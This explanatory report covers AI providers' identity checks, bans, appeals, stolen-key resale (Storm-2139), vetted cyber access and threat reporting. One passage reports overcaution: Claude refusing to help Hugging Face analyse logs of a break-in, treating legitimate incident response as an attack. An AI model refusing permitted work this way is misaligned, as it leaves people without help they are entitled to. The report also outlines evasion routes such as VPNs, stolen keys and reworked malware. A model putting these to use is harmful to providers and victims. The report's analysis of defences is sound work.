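OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some users to prove who they are. The table gives the main requirements from OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

| Check | What the company asks for | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, individuals | A physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie | Several more attempts, then a request for help from staff |
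| Anthropic, organisations | Legal name, address and registration number, plus the representative's photo ID and sometimes a selfie | The same |
| OpenAI, individuals | A physical government photo ID and, if requested, a selfie | The user keeps any existing access, but staff can't override the result |
| OpenAI, businesses | Legal name, address and intended use, plus a tax or registration number and official documents if requested | The same |

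Anthropic's checks may also produce a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software can compare with another picture of the same face. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the policy that took effect on July 8 would apply only to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. Anthropic's help page is broader, saying that users may see a verification request when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks.

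In practice, most people are exempt from identity checks. Anthropic's July policy covers its Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) reported in June that the consumer rules did not yet affect business users. Organisations can still face Anthropic's separate business check. OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for identification, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says it makes no exceptions for those it asks. Huxiu adds that adults whom OpenAI's age-prediction system mistakes for minors may have to show a document and take a selfie, although OpenAI learns only that they are adults.

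Because of these exemptions, a banned user who opens a new account may never have to show an identity document. Even if they do, the provider can recognise them by name only if it knew who was behind the old account. Identity checks on new users therefore do little to keep out people banned from anonymous accounts, though they would help if the provider had to ban the same people again.

Identity checks are more useful against operators who need thousands of accounts. OpenAI lets an individual verify only one account or organisation, and says further attempts may result in blocked access. If every account required verification, a distillation network of 25,000 accounts would need documents from 25,000 people.

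The limit on reusing an ID has also blocked honest developers. When OpenAI introduced organisation checks in 2025, each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, Singh reported in Business Standard. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, one developer said that after verifying a personal account, they could not verify a business account older than ChatGPT. A reply suggested finding another ID or waiting 90 days.

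### Regional restrictions

People also get around regional blocks. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, yet it has banned a group of Korean-language accounts whose activity was consistent with that of North Korean hackers, though it could not confirm who they were. It also banned a user who may have reached ChatGPT from China through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location.

Checking documents doesn't solve this problem, because a passport shows its holder's citizenship, not where they live. In October 2026, people with Russian passports said Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts after they completed identity checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a paying subscriber who said they lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar suspensions.

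Nobody has established that nationality was the reason. Anthropic's published rules don't exclude Russian citizens, and one user received an unauthenticated message saying that staff had confirmed "a large number of signals" of policy violations. The reason may instead be where the accounts were opened. One version of Anthropic's help page lists opening an account in an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban after verification, which could affect someone who signed up in Russia and later emigrated. If Anthropic did treat a Russian passport as a sign of location, it would be banning people who had left Russia.

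### Storm-2139 and the trade in stolen keys

None of these checks stops someone who uses an account that another person has already verified. The best-documented example is a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which sold access to AI services through stolen keys. Microsoft has not shown that any banned user came back this way, but the group sold the kind of access a banned user would need.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft's investigation found that thieves had collected the keys from public websites. The illicit content led to their detection, and they might have gone unnoticed for longer if they had generated ordinary marketing copy.

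Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images. Providers often offered different levels of service at different prices. Much of the output was sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. When the court papers became public in January, members began blaming one another. Some posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, while others emailed the lawyers to accuse other members. On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld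 their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft (2025) asked the court for damages and for orders to stop the defendants' conduct. A lawsuit can target people who have no accounts to close, and it can take away the website they sell from. But Microsoft named the four defendants seven months after the discovery, and an American court has little power over someone in Iran.

It is unclear how well the action worked. Microsoft said the seizure had effectively disrupted the group's ability to run its service, but conceded that "no disruption is complete in one day". It did not publish how many stolen keys were in use before and after the seizure. One email to its lawyers, dated January 11, accused a member of the group of using and selling Azure access, apparently still at that time. Another claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users. Both tips are weak evidence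 and may have come from rivals, but if the second was even roughly right, many customers would have been looking for a new supplier.

### Vetted access to the strongest models

For their most capable models, providers have begun to let in approved users instead of trying to recognise everyone they have banned. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It planned to release the model broadly but limit its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

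Daybreak, OpenAI's vetting programme for security work, has two levels, according to OpenAI's overview. Daybreak Blue makes some models less likely to refuse defensive work, such as analysing malware. Individual applicants must be adults, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device whose secret can't be copied. Daybreak Red, which covers tasks such as simulated attacks, is normally open only to organisations.

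GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that API requests to it must by default come from approved networks. This restriction would have seriously hindered Storm-2139, because a key copied from a public website would not work on the thief's own network.

Google and Anthropic have made similar choices. Riley notes that Google gave vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon when it launched the model in September, and that a week later Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program around three levels of access.

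Daybreak users may not resell their access or share it with outsiders. However, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI now lets some partner companies build these models into products for their own clients. This partly recreates the reseller problem, since OpenAI has to rely on each partner to know who its clients are.

Vetting also shuts out legitimate users. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and support staff can't override or explain a failed verification. OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't guarantee approval.

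Vetted access is probably the strongest of these measures, but it restricts only capabilities that most users don't need. Stop News needed scripts and translations, which it could get from an ordinary account.

### The argument over identity checks

Requiring identification from everyone would make it harder for banned users to return to ordinary accounts. It would also correct some matching errors, because a banned user's sister, for example, could show that she is a different person. In the earlier example, most of the 29,701 innocent people could clear themselves this way. But they would have to hand over a document, and if 3% had no acceptable one, about 890 would stay locked out.

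People without acceptable documents often have the least power to complain. Neither company accepts expired IDs, digital IDs or temporary paper ones, which excludes some people waiting for a replacement. OpenAI does accept residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which should help some migrants, but only from countries it supports.

Anonymity matters to many more people. Someone may ask a chatbot about an illness, a violent partner or a government they fear because the question isn't tied to their name. Anthropic says it uses identity data only to confirm who someone is and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and never to train models. But it also says it may have to disclose the data in response to valid legal demands, so its promise about how it uses the data can't fully reassure a dissident.

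Collecting ID images and selfies also creates the risk of a breach, and people can't change their face as they would a stolen password. Anthropic leaves the images with Persona, an outside verification company, and looks at them there when necessary, for example to review an appeal. This keeps the images out of Anthropic's own systems, but users have to trust a second company. SC Media notes that users have criticised Persona's data retention policies and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel. One critic predicted in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that such biometric data would be "auctioned off" when a partner went bankrupt.

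Providers could reduce this risk by deleting the images soon after a check and keeping only a protected code derived from the document number. The code would let them recognise the same document if a banned user presented it again, but not the same person with a different document.

The case for checks is strongest where one user can do serious damage, as with advanced hacking tools, or where an operator needs accounts in bulk. It is much weaker for ordinary conversation, where checks would burden hundreds of millions of people and a determined offender could still use a stolen account. Checks could also drive some users to models that nobody monitors. Huxiu quotes a ChatGPT user who responded to the new checks by suggesting an immediate switch to a model running on a private computer.

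## Wrongful bans and appeals

A provider that bans millions of accounts will ban some people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, so an error rate of one in a thousand would have locked out 11,400 innocent users. A wrongly banned user may lose access to the model, years of saved conversations and any paid credit.

### How innocent people lose access

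Detectors sometimes flag harmless text. In a forum post titled *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter wrote that OpenAI had closed their account after they pasted in résumés from candidates for red-team jobs, which involve attacking a company's systems at its request to test them. We have only the user's word for this, and the user was guessing that the résumés were the cause. The guess is plausible, since Anthropic's classifiers once flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

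Some users lose access because of someone else's behaviour. A provider may link them to a banned relative who uses the same laptop, or a thief may misuse their API key. When Anthropic pauses an organisation over unusual activity, even members whose own accounts are in good standing lose access to it.

Shared details may also have contributed to a wave of account closures that ChatGPT users reported in early November. A few days earlier, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), OpenAI had begun limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. Many of the closed accounts had reportedly been shared or used for resale, but some users said theirs were only for personal use. The link between the closures and the new limits is speculation, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified.

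### The June suspensions

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces the company's status updates. OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and acknowledged within two hours that it had "incorrectly suspended" some users. At 20:53 it said that everyone affected should have received an email, but 26 minutes later it was finding more affected users. It closed the incident almost 17 hours after it started investigating. The updates don't explain the cause or say how many accounts were suspended.

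A provider can reverse bans caused by a technical failure without judging anyone's conduct, but it has to work out which users the failure affected. In *Account Deactivated*, a user called rvarella wrote that they received a ban email on June 5 and then an automated rejection of their appeal. OpenAI's support account confirmed the technical failure and suggested appealing again, which rvarella said the system wouldn't allow. Support then replied that "the appropriate team" had reviewed the account, that the outcome was unchanged, and that it could provide no more information.

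OpenAI may have had a good reason to ban rvarella on the day of the fault, but outsiders can't tell, and rvarella said they didn't understand what they were accused of. Because OpenAI's first list of affected users was incomplete, it should have rechecked every ban from that day, whether or not the user appealed.

### The researcher and the television

The October case involved a security researcher who posts as @log4j and had reverse-engineered the software of a 2025 Samsung television. *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* (Borja, 2026) covered the researcher's claim that the sets also capture screenshots for advertising. *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI closed the researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse" on October 23, two days after the researcher published the work. The account held about $500 in credit.

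On November 3, the researcher posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored access. Much of the rest comes from the researcher alone, who says that they worked only on their own devices, that they never used OpenAI's models to find vulnerabilities or write attack code, and that the television work led to the ban. OpenAI gave no reason for the ban in the email and did not mention reverse engineering.

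Screenshots can mislead. BleepingComputer reported that Anthropic said a viral message telling a Claude user they had been "banned and reported to authorities" was not real. In this case, however, some support comes from OpenAI's side. On October 26, an OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote publicly that such blocks were mostly accidental, that the boundary was hard to draw, and that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had never banned reverse engineering. Puri (2026) also reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* that OpenAI called the Codex blocks accidental.

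If the television caused the ban, the detector may have correctly identified reverse engineering without any information about who owned the device. A reviewer could have checked ownership in minutes by asking for a receipt or reading what the researcher had already published, but the researcher waited 11 days.

Safeguards can block legitimate security work even when no one is banned. 新智元 also reports that when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in this year, Claude often refused to help because its safeguards treated logs of the attack as an attack. Staff switched to an open model on their own machines and used it to reconstruct about 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

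### Appealing to Anthropic and OpenAI

Banned Claude users can still log in, and must do so to reach the appeal form. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeatedly violating the usage policy, opening an account in an unsupported location, and breaching the terms of service as reasons for a ban. Anthropic's Safeguards team handles appeals. The company sets no deadline and warns that replies are taking longer than normal.

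People on consumer plans can export their conversations or delete their accounts from the same screen, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. The page doesn't cover what happens to unused subscriptions or credit.

OpenAI locks the user out completely. In another thread titled *Account Deactivated*, a user who lost access on July 9 quoted a login message saying the account had been "deleted or deactivated". An email told them only that OpenAI had detected activity its policies did not permit. In the recruiter's and the television researcher's cases, OpenAI did name the category, "Cyber Abuse".

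To appeal, the user follows a link in the email or fills in a web form. OpenAI asks for the user and organisation IDs and any relevant context, which is hard to supply without knowing which conversation caused the problem. Support staff pass the appeal to another team, and they told rvarella they could not say how long a review would take. The recruiter quoted a rejection saying that OpenAI "will no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case", and suspected that no person had read the appeal because other users had received the same sentence. The shared wording is weak evidence, since human reviewers also use standard replies, but OpenAI could easily tell users whether a person had reviewed their case.

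Support sent rvarella to OpenAI's Privacy Portal for a copy of their data, but at least one other locked-out user reported that the portal offered no export. Getting a refund is also awkward, because OpenAI's *How do I request a refund for my ChatGPT subscription* tells customers who subscribed on the web to log in to the account they used to subscribe, which a banned user can't do.

Providers should handle requests for data and refunds separately from the appeal. Someone banned by mistake may need their files the same day, and even someone who deserved the ban may have a fair claim to unused credit. The provider can still withhold dangerous material, such as malware or weapons instructions.

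### What European law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services, which store information at a user's request, to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they close an account because its content was illegal or broke their terms. They must explain the facts and the rule they relied on, whether they used automation, and how the user can challenge the decision.

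Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, have further duties unless they are small companies. They must let users complain for free for at least six months, and they can't rely on software alone to decide complaints. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, although its decision isn't binding.

These rules are hard to apply to chatbots because a provider stores private conversations, which resembles hosting, but doesn't publish them. The complaint rules for platforms are therefore more likely to cover features for sharing content publicly than an ordinary private chat. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the act. It doesn't list them, but its references to blocking web addresses through a search provider suggest that web search is one.

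The duties apply when a company bans a user because it objects to information the user provided, so they may not cover a ban for connecting from an unsupported country. A provider could avoid having to make these distinctions by giving every banned user a statement of reasons and a human review.

### What the appeal figures show

The latest figures come from the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. The table compares them with figures from the January 2026 and 2025 editions and from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages are calculated from the rounded counts.

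| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

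In the latest period, bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. A larger share of Anthropic's bans may have been mistaken, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or a single bad batch of bans may explain many of the reversals. Readers can't distinguish between these explanations using the published totals.

Neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans, because it is unclear how many innocent people appeal or how often reviewers decide their cases correctly. The two hypothetical scenarios below both match Anthropic's latest totals and assume that every successful appeal came from an innocent person.

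| | Few wrongful bans | Many wrongful bans |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent accounts banned | 60,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Innocent users who appeal | 48,000 | 100,000 |
| Innocent users who succeed | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Offenders who appeal and fail | 350,000 | 298,000 |
| Wrongful bans as a share of all bans | 0.5% | 8.8% |

In the second case, 90% of innocent users never appeal. Some may miss the email or move to another chatbot. But offenders lose little by appealing, and one operator may run thousands of the banned accounts.

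A provider could estimate the real rate of wrongful bans by having fresh reviewers examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. If they found 40 mistakes in 2,000 bans, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. This is much easier than measuring recall, because the provider already has a list of everyone it has banned. The reviewers would still make some mistakes, particularly if the provider had deleted the evidence.

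### How much to tell a banned user

An innocent user needs to know what they are accused of, but an offender can use the same explanation to avoid detection next time. ChatGPT reportedly gave the Tumbler Ridge attacker such an explanation.

A sensible default would be to tell banned users which rule and conversation led to the ban, but keep the detection method secret. Someone who used a model to write phishing emails already knows that they did it, so naming the rule and the conversation reveals little. They would learn far more from the classifier's threshold or the phrase investigators searched for. The recruiter wouldn't need either to explain the résumés. The provider could withhold more when an explanation would endanger someone or interfere with a police investigation.

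Explaining the reason for a ban works less well for linked accounts. A woman wrongly matched to her banned brother can't defend herself unless she knows that the provider has confused them. But if the provider tells banned users that their payment cards matched, real offenders learn to change cards. The provider could instead tell her only that it suspects a link to a banned account, and offer her an identity check.

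It is hard to justify keeping the broken rule secret in a ban notice when Anthropic has already accepted more openness about individual requests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported in June that the company would disclose when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. An attacker can reword a request and immediately see whether that notice disappears, while a ban notice that names the rule gives them less to experiment with.

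### Warnings, vetting and outside review

A warning might have spared the recruiter and the television researcher a ban, because they could have explained their work while keeping access to their files. Anthropic already warns users whose prompts appear to break its rules, and lets them dispute a warning by email. For API customers, it bases warnings on violations across the whole account. But a warning also gives a real offender time to act, so providers should skip it when an attack is under way. A warning also would not help with a fault like the one in June, when the affected users had done nothing to be warned about.

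Vetted access should prevent some mistaken bans of security researchers and biologists, but it may not protect them from bans for other reasons. In November, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber said that OpenAI had deactivated their account without notice even though they belonged to its cybersecurity access programme and used a physical security key. 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) reports that the user suspected that connecting through VPN servers in different regions had caused the deactivation. Providers could require a person to approve any permanent ban on a vetted account, but still freeze the account immediately if it appears to have been stolen.

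Outside review would also help because Anthropic's Safeguards team both designs the detection systems and handles appeals, so it may be reluctant to find fault with its own work. The main outside pressure on a provider now is publicity, and rvarella complained of not having "thousands of followers to make noise". The television case attracted press coverage before OpenAI reversed the ban, although nobody has shown that the coverage caused the reversal.

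Reviewing all 398,000 of Anthropic's appeals at ten minutes each would have taken about 66,000 hours, or roughly 64 people working full-time for six months. Anthropic could afford that, but it would be a lot for an independent body, which would also have to read many private conversations. Outside reviewers could instead check a random sample of rejected appeals, with the users' consent. If they disagreed with 25 out of 500 rejections, and that rate held for all 356,000 appeals that didn't succeed, Anthropic would have wrongly rejected about 17,800.

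## Repairing safeguards, sharing findings and publishing figures

Reversing a mistaken ban helps one user, but the same fault will lead to more mistaken bans until someone repairs the detector. When a provider finds an offender late, closing the account doesn't fix the gap in detection either, so the provider also needs to find out why it missed the misuse.

### Repairing what failed

A reviewer can start by reconstructing the case from the earliest request still on record, checking what the system did at each point. The right repair depends on what failed. If the classifier scored the requests as harmless, it needs retraining. If it flagged them but nobody reviewed them, the provider needs more reviewers or better triage, and retraining would only lengthen the queue. If the provider had no text to check, as can happen under zero data retention, a better classifier won't help much.

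A classifier's new training examples should include the conversations it missed, reworded versions of them, and harmless conversations that look similar. For example, a classifier might miss a group that kept having a model rebuild malware until antivirus software stopped recognising it. Engineers would add the group's conversations, along with others in which security staff analyse malware without disguising it. Without the harmless examples, the classifier may learn to flag anyone who mentions antivirus software.

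A provider that retrains its detectors only on offenders they caught will mostly get better at catching similar people. Cases from outside tips are especially valuable because they show what the detectors missed. After a tip led Anthropic to the Wagner-funded radio station, it built automated detections from the operation's behaviour.

Guru and colleagues describe broader repairs that followed their study of 832 banned accounts. Anthropic updated its classifiers and expanded its probes to cover techniques common among the highest-risk users. It is also developing signals to detect agents that carry out many steps of an attack unaided or choose their own next target inside a network. On its most capable models, it now blocks some requests as they arrive, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft. Its Cyber Verification Program handles work that both attackers and defenders do.

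The focus on agents makes sense, since 80% of the users in the study had misused Claude Code. But not many of them had used Claude to move through a victim's network, so engineers have few real examples of the strongest warning sign. Guru and colleagues don't report how much more misuse the new detectors catch, or how many honest network administrators they flag.

Providers should test a repair on conversations they kept out of the training data, on new attempts by testers who haven't seen the training examples, and on ordinary traffic. The number of attempts matters. If the repaired classifier catches all n of them, the highest miss rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

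highest plausible miss rate = 3 ÷ n

Thirty successful tests therefore leave room for a miss rate of about 10%, and 300 for about 1%.

Once the new detector works, the provider should run it over stored conversations as well as new ones to find other accounts with the same pattern. Investigators can also search outside the provider's logs. Anthropic tied about 70 apparently independent news sites to a single Claude account because the sites used the same hosting.

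### Warning the victims

Victims need a warning before any of this work is finished, and the provider may know things they can't easily discover. The French-speaking hacktivist who used stolen keys had poisoned one victim's backups, so restoring them would have reinfected the system. The Russian espionage group used malware designed to stop victims' computers from receiving security updates. Telling these victims only that they had been hacked would have left them exposed.

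Some warnings are useful only if they arrive quickly. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which work like temporary passes, from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. The companies needed to cancel those tokens before the thieves could use them. Anthropic says it contacted victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates but does not say how many or how soon.

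### Passing findings to other companies

The easiest findings to share are technical indicators, such as the network addresses and web domains an attacker used and the fingerprints of malicious files. A company can search its own records for them without knowing how the provider found them. Providers also benefit from other people's indicators. OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already reported.

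But indicators go out of date quickly. Changing a single character in a file gives it a new fingerprint, and attackers can rent new addresses. Descriptions of behaviour last longer because attackers need more effort to change how they work. MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques gives companies common terms for describing behaviour, but it has no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour.

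Publishing an indicator also alerts the attacker, who may then stop using it, which is one reason to share it privately first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs one channel for this. According to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. They can share flaws such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), threats of unauthorised access to models, and evidence of dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their detectors.

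Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used the agreement to develop test data on cyber and biological risks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements but doesn't say how many. *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), an outside assessment by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, said the details of how the agreement is implemented and used are unclear.

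The agreement also seems to leave out a lot of ordinary misuse. A romance scam doesn't attack a model or require a dangerous capability, so the three categories don't obviously cover it, even if the scammers use several members' models. Companies can still warn each other directly, as OpenAI did with Anthropic about the Kenyan operation. They can also widen what they share through the Forum. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet announced plans in April to exchange information there about Chinese-linked industrial espionage.

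Sharing is also limited to the Forum's members, so a user banned by all six companies can go to xAI or a Chinese provider. The Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report to a regulator. This is probably right, though it also serves the members' interests.

### From the first threat report to the 2026 editions

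Companies share findings with everyone else through public threat reports. OpenAI published its first, on hackers tied to governments, in February 2024. The Future of Life Institute lists several more up to June 2025, and OpenAI then published reports in October 2025 and in February and June 2026, as well as accounts of single cases. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. Google published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the fourth edition that year, on November 16. Microsoft published *AI as tradecraft* on March 6, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, and its *Digital Defense Report* (2026) also covers AI.

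OpenAI tends to say more about harm than about detection. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) arranges scam cases under headings such as actor, behaviour and impact, with no heading for how the company found the accounts. One case concerns a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that advertised to young men in Indonesia. The scammers' own messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. In another case, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money for fraud victims. The FBI had issued a public warning about this scam, which provided some outside evidence.

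Anthropic's September report describes in broad terms how each influence operation was discovered and rates its reach on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from one, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to six. The Central African radio operation scored four because a real station broadcast its material every day. The network of 70 fake news sites scored only two, despite publishing thousands of articles. OpenAI uses the same scale, so readers can compare the two companies' influence cases. For computer intrusion, Anthropic tries to describe how much AI added to an attack's speed, scale and depth, which means estimating what the attackers could have done without it.

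Google can see some attacks from the victim's side because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for the organisations affected. Google based its May edition partly on Mandiant's work. In a summary of that edition, Google said it believed a criminal had used AI to develop a tool that exploits a previously unknown software flaw. It said its discovery of the tool "may have prevented" a large-scale attack, but outsiders can hardly test that claim. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) reports that the company seized 330 domains belonging to Tycoon2FA, a phishing service. That figure does not measure how many people the service had harmed.

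### What the critics say

Critics complain that companies choose which cases to publish, withhold most of the evidence and benefit from the publicity. Anthropic's November 2025 report on Chinese espionage was easy to criticize because it lacked technical indicators. The Stack quoted a critic who said Anthropic had spent the whole piece highlighting how useful its AI was for intrusions.

Critics can also point to OpenAI's June 2026 report, which described one Chinese-linked campaign against American data centres and another connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI found no evidence that either had spread to a real audience, but presented them as a threat to the infrastructure behind American technological leadership. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in that infrastructure. The campaigns may well have been real, but it is fair to wonder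 whether OpenAI would have published a report on an equally unsuccessful campaign about a subject unrelated to its business, such as farm subsidies.

Later reports address some of these complaints. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists attackers' network addresses, domains and Telegram groups, and offers a full list of the fake news sites separately. Microsoft's analysis of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks also supports Anthropic's account of how they worked.

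But indicators can confirm an attack without showing that the attacker used Claude. For example, readers can look up a Sputnik Africa post that Anthropic says matches Claude's output exactly, but only Anthropic has the output. The new indicators also concern other campaigns, so they don't help anyone check who was behind the 2025 espionage. They don't make the choice of cases less selective either. Providers could address that by publishing a few lines on a random sample of closed cases alongside the most striking ones.

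### Measures of a programme's quality

Outsiders cannot judge a whole programme from the published cases alone, so they need broader figures, such as detection lag. This figure would be more useful if providers split it into stages: from the first banned request to the first flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to the ban. A long wait between flag and review suggests too few staff rather than a weak classifier.

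A provider could measure recall by having testers open accounts and act out misuse against dummy targets without telling the reviewers. The testers would know when each account started and what it did, so they could measure how long detection took as well as the share of accounts caught. Anthropic and Google have published tests of individual classifiers, but planted accounts would also test the reviewers and the account linking.

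A provider can count only the returning users it recognises, so a poor matching system makes the rate of return after bans look too low. Testers could check the matching by opening new accounts under different details after being banned. Counts of bans reversed on appeal can also miss wrongful bans, because many innocent users may never appeal. For harm before containment, providers could report how many organisations an offender breached or how much money people lost, and say which figures come from the offender's own claims.

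| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | Partial dates for some cases | Dates for a few cases, such as the distillation campaign | Microsoft dated its discovery of Storm-2139; no regular figure found |
| Recall on planted accounts | None found | None found | None found |
| Rate of return after bans | Individual cases only | Individual cases only, such as Stop News | None found |
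| Reversals on appeal | Totals every six months | None found | None found |
| Harm before containment | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case |
| Total accounts banned | Every six months | None found | None found |

OpenAI's promised community safety report may fill some of these gaps.

The total number of bans looks simple but is hard to interpret, because it depends on several things at once:

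accounts banned = offending accounts × recall + innocent accounts banned

The number of accounts Anthropic banned rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If the number of offending accounts had stayed the same and wrongful bans were negligible, recall (the share of offending accounts that were banned) would have risen by the same factor. Recall can't exceed 100%, so this is possible only if Anthropic had previously been catching less than about 13% of offending accounts. Otherwise, part of the rise must come from something else, such as more misuse, more wrongful bans or stricter rules.

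More offending accounts don't necessarily mean more offenders, either. A reseller who loses 5,000 accounts, opens 5,000 more and loses those too adds 10,000 to the total. Anthropic has also changed how it describes the bans. In August 2025, it referred only to violations of its usage policy (Anthropic, 2025). By January 2026, it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. If the earlier totals left out bans under those other rules, they aren't fully comparable with the later ones.

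Planted accounts could help show whether a rise in bans comes from better detection or more misuse. Suppose a provider correctly bans 1,000 offending accounts in one half-year and 3,000 in the next, while the share of planted accounts it catches rises from 20% to 60%. Dividing the bans by the share caught gives an estimate of 5,000 offending accounts in both periods, so better detection explains the whole increase in bans. If the share caught had stayed at 20%, the estimate would have tripled to 15,000. This method works only if the planted accounts behave like those of real offenders, and testers can't imitate kinds of misuse that nobody has discovered.

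Anthropic breaks down its child safety figures by detection method, which makes them easier to interpret. In the first half of 2026, it made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, of which 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for images missing from the hash databases (Anthropic, 2026). If the total rises next time, readers could see whether the classifier was responsible. Anthropic could also break down its 11.4 million bans by detection method and by the rule broken.

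## What laws, codes and standards expect of developers

Providers mostly decide for themselves how to look for misuse, whom to ban and which figures to publish. Lawmakers have focused more on what a company does after something has gone badly wrong, and some of their deadlines are so short that a company can meet them only if it has prepared in advance.

### Preparing for an incident

The usual reference on preparation is SP 800-61, the incident-response guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary for private companies. Older editions described a cycle that ended with a review after the incident. Revision 3, from April 2025, treats improvement as continuous and advises organisations to share lessons as soon as they find them, because recovery from a large incident can take months.

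NIST wrote the guidance for organisations defending their own systems, but most of it also applies to misuse by customers. Its definition of an incident includes violations of "acceptable use policies", which, read literally, would make each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 an incident. A provider's written plan therefore has to start by defining which cases are serious enough to handle outside the ordinary review queue. Sensible triggers would be a death, a confirmed break-in or a credible weapons project.

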